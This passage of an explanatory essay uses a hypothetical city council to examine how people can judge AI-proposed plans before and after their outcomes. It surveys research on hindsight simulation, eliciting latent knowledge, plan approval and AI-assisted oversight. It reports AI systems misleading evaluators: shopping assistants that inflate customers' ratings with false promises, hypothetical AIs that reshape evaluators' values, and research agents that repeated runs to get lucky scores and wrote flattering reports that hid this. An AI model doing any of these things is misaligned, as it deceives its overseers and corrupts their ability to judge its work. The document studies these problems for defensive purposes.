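If an accurate description can lead outsiders to admire an unhappy town, the council might prefer to rely on people who know how a plan turned out. The council can't wait thirty years to choose a plan, but an AI could simulate those years, and councillors could rate each plan after seeing the simulated result.

Research on AI training seems to give contradictory advice about whether people should judge before or after the outcome. In experiments with AI shopping assistants, people's ratings became much more useful once they knew the outcome. But researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge warn against trusting people who have lived through an outcome, because the AI may have changed what those people want.

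### Ratings that an AI can talk up

When people rate an AI's advice straight after a conversation, they have to guess how well the advice will work, and the AI has just influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards an AI for making people too optimistic as well as for helping them.

Their argument starts from utility, *U*, which measures how well things turn out by the person's own preferences. It adds up the benefit *r* at each point in time, with later benefits counting for less:

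U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. Let *s* be the state of the world after the conversation, including facts that the person can't check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The foresight value averages utility over *b*(*s*), the probabilities that the person gives to the possible states after talking to the AI:

V_foresight = Σ b(s) × E[U | s]

The hindsight value uses *P*(*s*) instead, the probabilities according to a world model, which is a program that simulates what happens next:

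V_hindsight = Σ P(s) × E[U | s]

Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to a customer and one without it is worth −1. The world model predicts a 20% chance that this television has 8K resolution, so the hindsight value of buying it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the assistant has made the customer 90% sure that it does, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A more persuasive assistant could raise the foresight value almost to 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.6 as long as the world model is not given the conversation.

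Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses this difference. A customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, the world model simulates the result, and the evaluator sees that result before rating the assistant. The assistant gains much less from a false promise, because the evaluator finds out that it was false.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on small language models from 2023 and 2024. In their simulated marketplace, a larger model played the customers and judged the service. Each customer had one firm requirement and a choice of three products, whose features only the assistant could see. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. If they bought a suitable one, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

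One assistant trained on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. Training on simulated outcomes lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. This is a large improvement, but it started from far below the 0 that customers would have scored by buying nothing.

Those results came from PPO, a training method that keeps generating new answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, training on immediate ratings did less damage, and true utility averaged −0.51. PPO may have done more damage because generating new answers gave it more chances to find ones that exploited the judge's mistakes.

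### What shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people and 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used an assistant trained on simulated outcomes. Each participant needed a product that met a requirement, chose what to ask about, and read answers the assistant had generated in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

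| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Higher first ratings went with better purchases for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, but first ratings had no clear relation to true utility for the assistant trained on immediate ratings (p = .47). Similarly, a councillor's satisfaction with a plan on the day of the vote may indicate how good the plan is only if the AI presenting it is honest.

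People in this study tested the finished assistants, but an AI judge gave the feedback used to train them. Liang and colleagues checked this judge on ten scenarios with 30 people each, and it agreed with the majority every time. But with only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority three times in four would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time.

The outcomes were also simple and easy to check. Buyers reacted to one true statement about whether a product met a requirement the researchers had given them. So even the ratings after the outcome were judgements of a very short description, rather than of experience using the product. The study doesn't show that people could judge thirty simulated years of a city equally well.

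### What the simulation leaves out

An evaluator who sees what happened may still not know what else could have happened. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and one at $770. An assistant trained on simulated outcomes called the $950 one the only suitable choice, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, but the customer would have learned afterwards only that the dishwasher had the right racks, not that a cheaper one had them too.

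Councillors who saw only a simulation of the ridge could make the same mistake. They might like the city and never learn that a cheaper plan would have produced one just as good. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gives the evaluator complete information. For the council, this would mean simulating the rejected plans as well as the favourite.

A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort a comparison between two courses of action. If the simulation covers *N* steps after the decision, the error is at most

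γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits at each step. The largest difference in utility that two plans could ever have is (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), so the part that the simulation could miss is γᴺ⁺¹ of that.

Suppose each step is a year and the council gives each year 1% less weight than the one before. A five-year simulation could miss 0.99⁶, or about 94%, of the possible difference between two plans. A thirty-year simulation could still miss 73%. If the council gave each year 10% less weight instead, a thirty-year simulation could miss about 4%. The method's guarantee is therefore strongest for people who care little about the distant future. An AI trained on five-year simulations also has an incentive to postpone a plan's bad effects until year six.

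### A ten-second advertisement

Hindsight is also unreliable when the events being judged change what the judge wants. The shopping experiments could not reveal this weakness, because buying the wrong television doesn't change a customer's wants. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and very carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, devotes their time to making them, and would say, if asked, that things had turned out very well.

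The limited form of eliciting latent knowledge that Christiano and colleagues hope to achieve would not expose the marketer. It covers facts that people can already understand, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Nobody understands how ten seconds of video could lead to a love of paperclips five years later, so an AI could truthfully answer every question about facts people understand without revealing the manipulation.

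Their proposed defence assumes that this sort of manipulation is rare unless somebody arranges it. Before watching anything, the viewer has no strong preference among the many advertisements they might see. An AI could predict how the viewer would think after each one. If almost all of these possible future selves would dislike a world full of paperclips and only one would love it, that one is a poor guide to what the viewer wants, and nobody has to find out how the advertisement works to see this.

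An unusual conclusion can still be right. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most small changes to the composition of the air would slowly drive people mad. An AI that averaged over many atmospheres would find that sane people were the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let good reasons override the average, such as a situation's close resemblance to the conditions people are adapted to. They regard the whole approach as unfinished, partly because it needs reliable answers about futures that never happen.

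### Evaluators outside the outcome

The AI that carries out a plan may have reasons to manipulate people. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI whose task is to gain resources for people in a competitive economy. If training rewards the AI for how pleased those people are later, the AI may find it easier to change their standards than to gain the resources.

Their remedy, called decoupled feedback, is to separate the person who judges a world from the people who live in it. Let *H*ₑ(*t*) be the score that evaluator *e* gives to outcome *t*. If *e* lives in *t*, the AI can raise *H*ₑ(*t*) by improving *t* or by altering *e*. If *t* has had no effect on *e*, altering the people in *t* doesn't change *e*'s standards.

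A councillor who rates the ridge today gives decoupled feedback, because living on the ridge cannot yet have changed her. A future resident of the walled city could also give decoupled feedback by rating a prediction of life on the ridge, but a resident of the ridge could not do so by rating the ridge.

In a forum post about the report, the AI researcher Jonathan Uesato argues that people could lose this protection without noticing. Present evaluators can easily see that something has gone wrong in a world obsessed with paperclips, but they would find it much harder to judge a future with unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms. Its inhabitants might be happy because life there is good, or because something has altered their preferences. The evaluators may be tempted to score the future by how happy its inhabitants seem instead of judging it directly. They would still score it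 in advance, but their scores would depend on people whom the AI could have manipulated.

What evaluators see can also affect how much they judge for themselves. An evaluator who watches footage of people's daily lives has to decide whether those lives are good, but a resident who writes a report has already made much of that judgment. At the extreme, the AI would predict only the score a future resident would give, and the evaluator would copy it.

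The earlier list of facts about the ridge included one of this kind, that eleven in twelve residents are content. An evaluator who gives this more weight than the commute or the flood deaths is largely deferring to the residents. The council could have evaluators score the other facts first and reveal the residents' opinions afterwards. If a strange city's score then jumps, the council will know how much of the score depends on trusting the people there.

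Despite this warning, the council can follow the earlier advice to ask people who already live in similar conditions, provided the AI has had no opportunity to influence them. The contentment of people who moved to higher ground decades ago is good evidence about living there. The contentment predicted for residents under the AI's own plan is weaker evidence, because the AI may have found a way to produce contentment without good living conditions.

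Asking future people to judge a future other than their own would avoid some of the manipulation, but Uesato expected them to find other futures about as hard to understand as present evaluators do. Christiano replied that future people would at least be wiser, and would probably have learned everything an AI from 2022 knew.

In another discussion, Christiano acknowledged a different problem: future people might favour their own world over the alternatives. If they reported that something in their past had gone wrong, the AI might choose a different course, and they would never exist. Even people with no other reason to mislead might therefore hesitate to answer honestly.

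### False hopes and altered values

The two lines of work address different errors, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the formulas for foresight and hindsight value, the AI can change a person's beliefs, *b*(*s*), but not their preferences. In the advertisement example, the viewer has come to want more paperclips, even though they may know exactly how many there are. Seeing an outcome corrects false beliefs about it but not preferences that the outcome produced.

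| Who gives the score, and from what | Can a sales pitch inflate the score? | Can the outcome alter the values behind the score? |
|---|---|---|
| A present evaluator, from the AI's pitch | Yes | No |
| A resident, from living with the result | Much less easily | Yes |
| A present evaluator, from an independent simulation | Much less easily | No |
| A present evaluator, from simulated residents' opinions | Much less easily | Yes, through the residents |

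A present evaluator with an independent simulation has the best chance of avoiding both errors, because she sees what the plan leads to before it has changed her. But she still has to judge a described outcome, and a councillor judging an entire city has a harder task than shoppers who only had to learn whether a television had the right resolution. She may give too much weight to the tram or to one resident's story, or reject a good society because it is unfamiliar. The simulation may correct her belief that the tram opens in year five, but she still has to decide how much a delay matters.

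A simulation also may not show what is really going on. A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* explains that if overseers knew everything the AI knew, training on their approval of its actions would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simulation gives overseers some of that knowledge, but the council would still need something like eliciting latent knowledge to find out whether the cheerful crowds in a simulated city were genuine.

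### When the same AI writes the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said to the customer. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt is one way to do this. In principle, the same AI could then both give the advice and simulate the result.

Liang and colleagues tested this by using the assistant's own model as the simulator. True utility averaged 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for training on immediate ratings, so nearly all of the benefit remained. But the simulator had a simple task, and they collected the feedback before training the assistants on it, so the model had no chance to learn that more flattering simulations would earn it higher ratings.

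It would be harder to keep the sales pitch out of a simulation of a city. A shopping simulation has to include which television the customer bought, but it can leave out what the assistant said about it. To simulate the ridge, an AI would have to read the plan itself, which could contain optimistic assumptions about land prices or soft ground. Those assumptions might carry over into the simulation.

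When an AI searches through many plans, simulator errors unrelated to the pitch also become dangerous. Hiding the pitch stops the AI from raising a plan's score by describing it more attractively, but the AI can still choose a plan that the simulator overrates. For instance, if the simulator always predicts that trams will run on time, the search will favour cities that depend heavily on trams. This risk was much smaller for the shopping assistants because they had only three products to recommend.

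Independence would be weaker still if training rewarded the AI for the ratings its simulations received, because each simulation would then be another attempt to win approval. Separate copies of the model could help, as long as training rewarded the copy writing simulations for accuracy rather than approval. But the two copies might still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data.

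The AI's pitch can also influence the evaluator's rating. In RLHS, the evaluator knows both what the assistant said and how the purchase turned out. This makes sense for rating an assistant, because honesty is part of its service. But when choosing a city, the council would do better to have evaluators score the simulation without reading the AI's case for the plan.

The council could test for some of these problems. It could give the simulator the same plan with an enthusiastic introduction and then with a gloomy one, and check whether the simulated city changes. It could also have two AI systems each propose a plan and simulate both, and then ask evaluators to score the results. The scores might look like this:

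| | System A's plan | System B's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated by system A | 80 | 62 |
| Simulated by system B | 68 | 74 |

In this invented example, plans average 77 points when the system that wrote them simulates them and 65 when the other system does. The 12-point gap suggests that the simulations are not independent of the plans. The gap might have a harmless cause, such as each system understanding its own plan better, but the council should find the cause before trusting either simulation. The test would miss any mistake that both systems make about both plans.

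### Judging one year at a time

Uesato concluded that people need to get better at judging described futures, and thought AI could help. An AI could summarise the arguments on both sides of a difficult question, or guide an evaluator through it part by part.

Christiano thought that people could avoid most of the difficult questions. He agreed that people in 2022 could not judge realistic distant futures, and that simply deferring to whoever lived in those futures would bring back the problem of manipulation. His answer was the chain of deference, in which people judge only the near future and leave later choices to their later selves.

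Over longer periods, somebody in 2028 would judge whether 2029 was going well, and somebody in 2029 would judge 2030. Meanwhile, an AI would protect people and keep their options open. People could take their time becoming wiser, without their judgement having to improve as fast as the AI's abilities.

The AI would not need to predict the opinions of distant generations in detail either. Christiano and colleagues think it could focus mostly on keeping people safe and gathering resources for them to use once they know what they want. This assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, and that people are content for AI to put off most of its larger projects.

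For the harbour city, the council would approve next year's survey of the ridge and perhaps one new street. Later councils, which would know how life on that street had turned out, would decide the shape of the finished city and whether thirty adults should bring up each child together.

A series of small steps, each approved by somebody, could lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could accumulate in this way, but consider the risk unavoidable because people's ordinary daily choices also affect who they will be tomorrow. Christiano still called the process "a bit scary" in the forum discussion, and had limited confidence that people would manage it well.

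Small changes add up to more when they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a city's values change by 2 points on some scale each year, too little for anyone to object. After thirty years, the city will typically be about 2 × √30 ≈ 11 points from where it started if the directions are random, but 60 points away if every change goes the same way. An AI that chose which small changes to offer could keep them going the same way, even if people were free to reject any of them. This weakens the comparison with ordinary life, where advertisers and governments also try to steer people but rarely control all the choices.

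A consistent direction of change doesn't prove that anyone has manipulated the city, since a society can also become much more tolerant through small, steady changes. Christiano suggests that people should decide beforehand which influences they want to be open to, so that they don't have to recognise every attempt at manipulation. He admits that listing these influences may be hard. People's views develop through contact with others, who are often competing for influence.

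Yearly approval works badly for steps that nobody can undo. If the council fills in the harbour in year three, a later council that regrets the decision can't reverse it. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, the AI predicts later judgements before it acts, so the regret of a much later council could count against filling in the harbour. Without such predictions, the council would have to treat that step as a thirty-year decision, even if little of the work took place that year.

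For the steps it can undo, the council could ask outsiders to check where the city is heading. Every five years, people from a town that had not followed the plan could read a full account of the city and say whether they would want to live there. If they disapprove, the council should find out what they object to, and whether residents ever knowingly chose it, before approving the next year's work. Their disapproval should not automatically stop the plan, because they might just find the city unfamiliar.

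## How well ratings of written plans match their results

A council that approves the ridge one year at a time can check its ratings by comparing each year's plan with its results. Researchers have run quicker versions of this check, in which they collect ratings of written plans, have people or AI systems carry the plans out, and see whether the highly rated ones turn out best. These plans take minutes or months to carry out and mostly concern research or computer tasks, so the studies test only part of the ability that the council needs.

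### Forty-three research ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) began with proposals for research on language models, some written by experts and the rest by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored all the proposals without knowing the source of each.

Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a proposal on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Fifty-eight reviewers scored the finished projects from 1 to 10, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

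| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly further on each and ended up lower. The final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but not that the human ideas were better.

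These averages fit the sceptic's third premise, that errors can be larger for some plans than for others, by enough to change which plan wins. The AI ideas led by 0.79 points overall in the early scores but trailed by 0.56 in the later ones. If the later scores stand for true value, raters initially overrated the AI ideas by 1.35 points more than the human ideas.

Early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. By the conversion used earlier for forecasts of feelings, an evaluator would pick the better of two ideas about 55% of the time for human ideas and 47% for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32.

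With so few projects, these correlations are very uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas and −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between ideas. If reliability were 0.5 both times the ideas were scored, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.2.

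### What reviewers overlooked

The researchers made about three changes per project, for both human and AI ideas. Some changes exposed weaknesses that had not been obvious in the proposals, such as an AI proposal's experiment on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six AI proposals and no human ones included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had praised a proposal for its planned work with native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human judges. But the AI ideas' scores fell by almost the same amount when Si and colleagues excluded these six projects.

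The change in what reviewers considered probably mattered more. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and described how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, almost all considered the actual results. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which they had rarely mentioned before.

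Some of the early scores may therefore have been reasonable estimates of how good each project would be if it worked. Accounting for the chance of failure can reverse the ranking of two projects, as with the ridge and the walls.

### A comparison where ratings did well

*IdeaReward* (2026) reports much better agreement. Two people ranked short, anonymous summaries of research ideas and settled disagreements by discussion. They ranked two summaries in half of the 200 cases and four in the other half. In 84.5% of cases, their first choice was the idea whose paper had done best with conference reviewers or received the most citations.

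The researchers took these ideas from finished papers, so the summaries described methods that somebody had already got to work and thought worth publishing. A council reading a proposal can't assume that about the methods in it. Conference decisions and citations also depend partly on whether other researchers find an idea appealing, and that is easier to guess from a summary than whether an untried method will work.

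*Edustories* (2026) asked education experts to predict the results of real classroom cases from written accounts. The experts were right between 57% and 64% of the time. They recognised 72% of the long-term successes, and most of their mistakes were failures that they classed as short-term successes. If councillors make the same mistake, they will approve some plans that seem likely to help for a year or two but never do.

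AI judges may make mistakes too. *HindSight* (2026) had an AI system propose research ideas using only papers published before a cutoff date, then looked for matching papers published later. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper (a rank correlation of −0.29). This is limited evidence of bad judgement, because few other people would be pursuing a truly novel idea, and an idea can be good even if nobody publishes it.

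### Three months and thirty years

The research projects tested foresight only over months because their designers kept them small. All the ideas were about how to word instructions to language models, and each was meant to take no more than three months. One person carried out each idea, having been told to stick to it, and reviewers could score the result soon afterwards. Over thirty years, by contrast, several later councils could change the plan for the ridge, and residents could change what they want from a city.

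Errors also may not grow steadily with the length of a plan. Si and colleagues' reviewers compared ideas in one narrow field, many of which may have been about equally good. A council choosing between a sound plan and a ruinous one might have an easier task. But the reviewers had years of experience with similar projects, and most councillors will never have moved a city. The reviewers' scores also don't measure whether people can tell what living in a described future would be like.

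Another limit is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. A current model might write ideas that hold up better, or ideas that are more convincing without being better, so the gap could now be smaller or larger.

### People approving an agent's plan

AI agents that book travel or move money provide a quicker test, because the result follows within minutes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six such tasks in a simulation. The agent, which ran on the old OpenAI model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out.

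He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the agent as it acted, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table covers the two groups that could not edit the plan, so everyone in it judged the same plans. The trust percentages are calculated from the published averages. The last column gives results only for the group that could neither edit the plan nor correct the agent.

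| Task | Quality of the plan, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 84% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | 3 | 94% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 96% | 95% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 85% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted both the three flawed plans and the three perfect plans 87% of the time, so their approval gave almost no information about which plans were sound. The plan for the currency exchanges put two transactions into a single step, so the agent always missed one, but most people saw nothing wrong.

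He and colleagues had expected that editing would make people more critical. They counted trust as well calibrated when someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one, which happened about 50% of the time in all four groups. Editing improved the plan for the currency exchanges, and correct results on that task rose from none to between 10% and 13%. But people also made perfect plans worse. Correct results for the alarms fell from about 92% to 78%, and the average quality of all plans fell slightly.

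The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error no reader of the plan could have seen. When people could correct the agent during the task, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and correct the agent got 56% right and found the work more demanding than people who could do neither, who got 54% right.

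Later work on plan approval describes similar habits. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system called HULA, where engineers approved 82% of the generated plans. The approval rate can't show whether the plans were good or the engineers were lenient, because it doesn't measure how the plans turned out. *Waypoint* also cites interviews with experienced developers, who sometimes reviewed less of an agent's code because they assumed the agent had followed its plan.

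Making an agent's reasoning clearer doesn't necessarily help people judge its work more accurately. In the last of three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, suggest having an AI system produce a rough draft of the result and do a quick test run from start to finish before starting the real work. They base this on how 16 professionals wrote instructions for long tasks, and have not tested whether it improves results. A test run would probably have revealed the missing currency exchange and the dataset that doesn't exist. The closest the council could come to this is moving one street first.

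### When the report of the result is too flattering

Waiting for results helps only if the council receives an honest account of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which AI agents wrote up their own work. The agents had to invent a method of training language models to match one that human researchers had recently published. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the published method, each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

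Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Yet both write-ups implied success. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out entirely.

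This is a small-scale example of the optimizer's curse. An evaluator who sees only the luckiest run can't tell whether its result reflects luck or a real improvement.

The write-ups also explained at length how the new techniques worked, although these did little, and hardly mentioned the earlier methods behind them. Owen and Bye note that the text was not directly untrue. A report on the first street of the ridge could mislead the council just as much if the system that planned the street also chose which months to measure and which residents to quote.

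Newer models did better but did not match the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of that method, probably from memory, and its write-up didn't mention the source. In the RLHS study of AI shopping assistants, ratings given after the outcome were informative partly because the researchers, who had nothing to sell, told buyers what they had bought. The council should likewise have outsiders decide in advance what to measure, and then measure it.

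### Scoring the parts first

Evaluators could score separate qualities of a plan before giving an overall verdict, but Si and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough to remove the error. Their reviewers scored novelty, excitement and effectiveness separately, and their initial scores for the AI ideas were still too high on all three. No group gave only an overall score, so the study can't show whether scoring qualities separately made the overall verdicts better or worse.

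Separate scores help people find out where a rating went wrong. The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.88 points for effectiveness and 1.05 for novelty, so reviewers had overestimated the ideas' effectiveness more than their novelty. A council that kept such records could learn which of its judgements to trust.

A single score can also combine qualities that are barely related. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) used AI models to measure the quality of the idea and of the execution in 953 economics papers, most of them AI-generated. The correlation between the two was only 0.10, so the quality of a paper's idea gave almost no indication of how well it was carried out.

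Each council vote divides naturally into three judgements: whether the plan will happen, what life under it would be like, and whether it would be good. Different people should score them. If one councillor scores all three after reading an attractive description of the city, she may score each one higher because she likes the city.

Records of earlier results could improve forecasts of whether a plan will work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) had language models predict the outcomes of AI experiments, using more than 2,600 records of real experiments. Giving a model lessons from past experiments of the same kind raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. Providing such lessons could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer. The result also supports the earlier advice to compare a plan with similar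 past projects, though these experiments were much more alike than any two cities are.

### Asking more people

Averaging works well when evaluators make different mistakes. Suppose each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of *σ*, and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation *ρ*. The error in the average of *n* evaluators then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If *σ* is 10 points and *ρ* is 0.3, five evaluators reduce the typical error from 10 points to 6.6, and 25 evaluators reduce it to 5.7. Adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 5.5, because they all share that part of the error.

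In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of combining people's judgments on a task with known answers. They asked people recruited online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If five people with that individual accuracy made independent mistakes and all the sentences were equally hard, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, evidently because people tended to misjudge the same sentences.

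The scores for research proposals were already averages, and they still favoured the AI ideas. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would have made the averages more precise without correcting the mistake. The council would gain more from evaluators who are likely to make different mistakes, such as a drainage engineer, a fishmonger and someone from a town that has already moved. They should write down their scores before they talk, because one confident speaker may sway the others.

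### When AI help becomes a substitute

Jain and colleagues tested a fact-checking AI both as a member of the panel and as an adviser to it. The AI searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it reported the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

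They then gave people different kinds of help with the hard sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The combined system reached 91.3% when the human majority had this kind of help.

Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence was less useful. When the AI was right, people did better, reaching about 86% compared with 71% without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, because they over-relied on it and accepted mistakes they would otherwise have caught. Evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

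In a later round, the recruits had more practice, and those working alone were right 82.7% of the time. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences. The council would therefore have to keep testing its AI adviser as its evaluators became more experienced.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up also led by Jain, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about subjects such as deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority answer from groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model's answer 65.3%. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either had given it would have been right 78.0% of the time.

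Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. The first offered three possible answers with reasons, and the second split the question into parts and filled in those where the AI was confident. Overall accuracy barely changed, reaching 61.7% with the first and 64.5% with the second. But on questions the AI got wrong, where people are most needed to correct it, human accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% with the first kind of help and 22% with the second.

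The results for agents' plans are closest to the council's problem. Without help, people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% with the three possible answers and to 84.9% with the question split into parts. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help seems to have made people more willing to approve plans in general. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between kinds of help are observational, so something else may explain part of the difference.

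They also looked for a way to choose between the human and AI answers. In 260 setups, even the best rule for each setup averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Jain and colleagues had succeeded on one task with a well-calibrated AI, but their method doesn't yet work reliably on harder and more varied questions.

Jain and colleagues cite mixed results for CriticGPT, an AI critic that looks for faults in another system's work. It outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the critic alone.

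### AI judges and small failures

If people struggle to check long plans, the council might have an AI check them instead. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on recordings of people completing computer tasks, half of which took 121 steps or more. Each task also had a second set of instructions that differed in one important detail. Pairing a recording with these instructions produced a failure that looked like competent work.

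In one example, the task was to draw a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed somebody drawing a pentagon. Every later step followed the instructions, so the finished file looked fine unless the judge checked the shape. On the harder tasks, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 90.0% of the failures but only 71.8% of the successes, an average of 80.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled more of the successes but missed a quarter of the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

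Failures with unwanted side effects were the hardest to identify. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a recording in which someone finished the project work but sent an update to the wrong channel. The judge found the work that the instructions asked for but missed an action that they hadn't asked for. A plan for the harbour city that delivers every promised tram but quietly closes a clinic would fail in the same way.

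Judging by the appearance of finished work alone gave misleading results. When Lù and colleagues showed one judge the recordings without any instructions, it called 98.9% of them successful. An AI judging plans for the ridge would need a precise list of what the council wanted, including what the plan must leave unchanged. Even then, a search through thousands of plans would tend to find the failures that the judge misses.

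### Help with facts and help with values

All these measurements of AI help depend on somebody knowing the right answer, such as whether a sentence is accurate or whether a logo has a triangle or a pentagon. The council can test an AI checker on such questions before using it, for instance by adding mistakes to an old construction plan and counting how many the checker finds.

Nobody can grade answers this way when the question is how much the fishing families matter. Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed for such questions because humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about what humans prefer. This argument is reasonable for what people want now, but less convincing for what they will want after moving, since people mispredict their own reactions. It also doesn't settle what the council owes to residents who are not yet born.

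An AI that helps councillors with facts can still influence their values. If it supplies ten accurate findings about flood deaths and one about the fish market, it draws their attention to the floods. A fixed list of topics limits this, as it does for outcome descriptions. Councillors can also decide what matters before they see the AI's recommendations.

To test how much influence remains, the council could give half its evaluators an AI's case for the ridge and the other half its case for the walls, with the same facts in both. It could then ask everyone how many years of higher taxes it would be worth paying to keep the fishing families together. If the two halves give very different answers, those answers partly reflect the AI's choice of argument, and the council should ask the question again of people who have read neither case.
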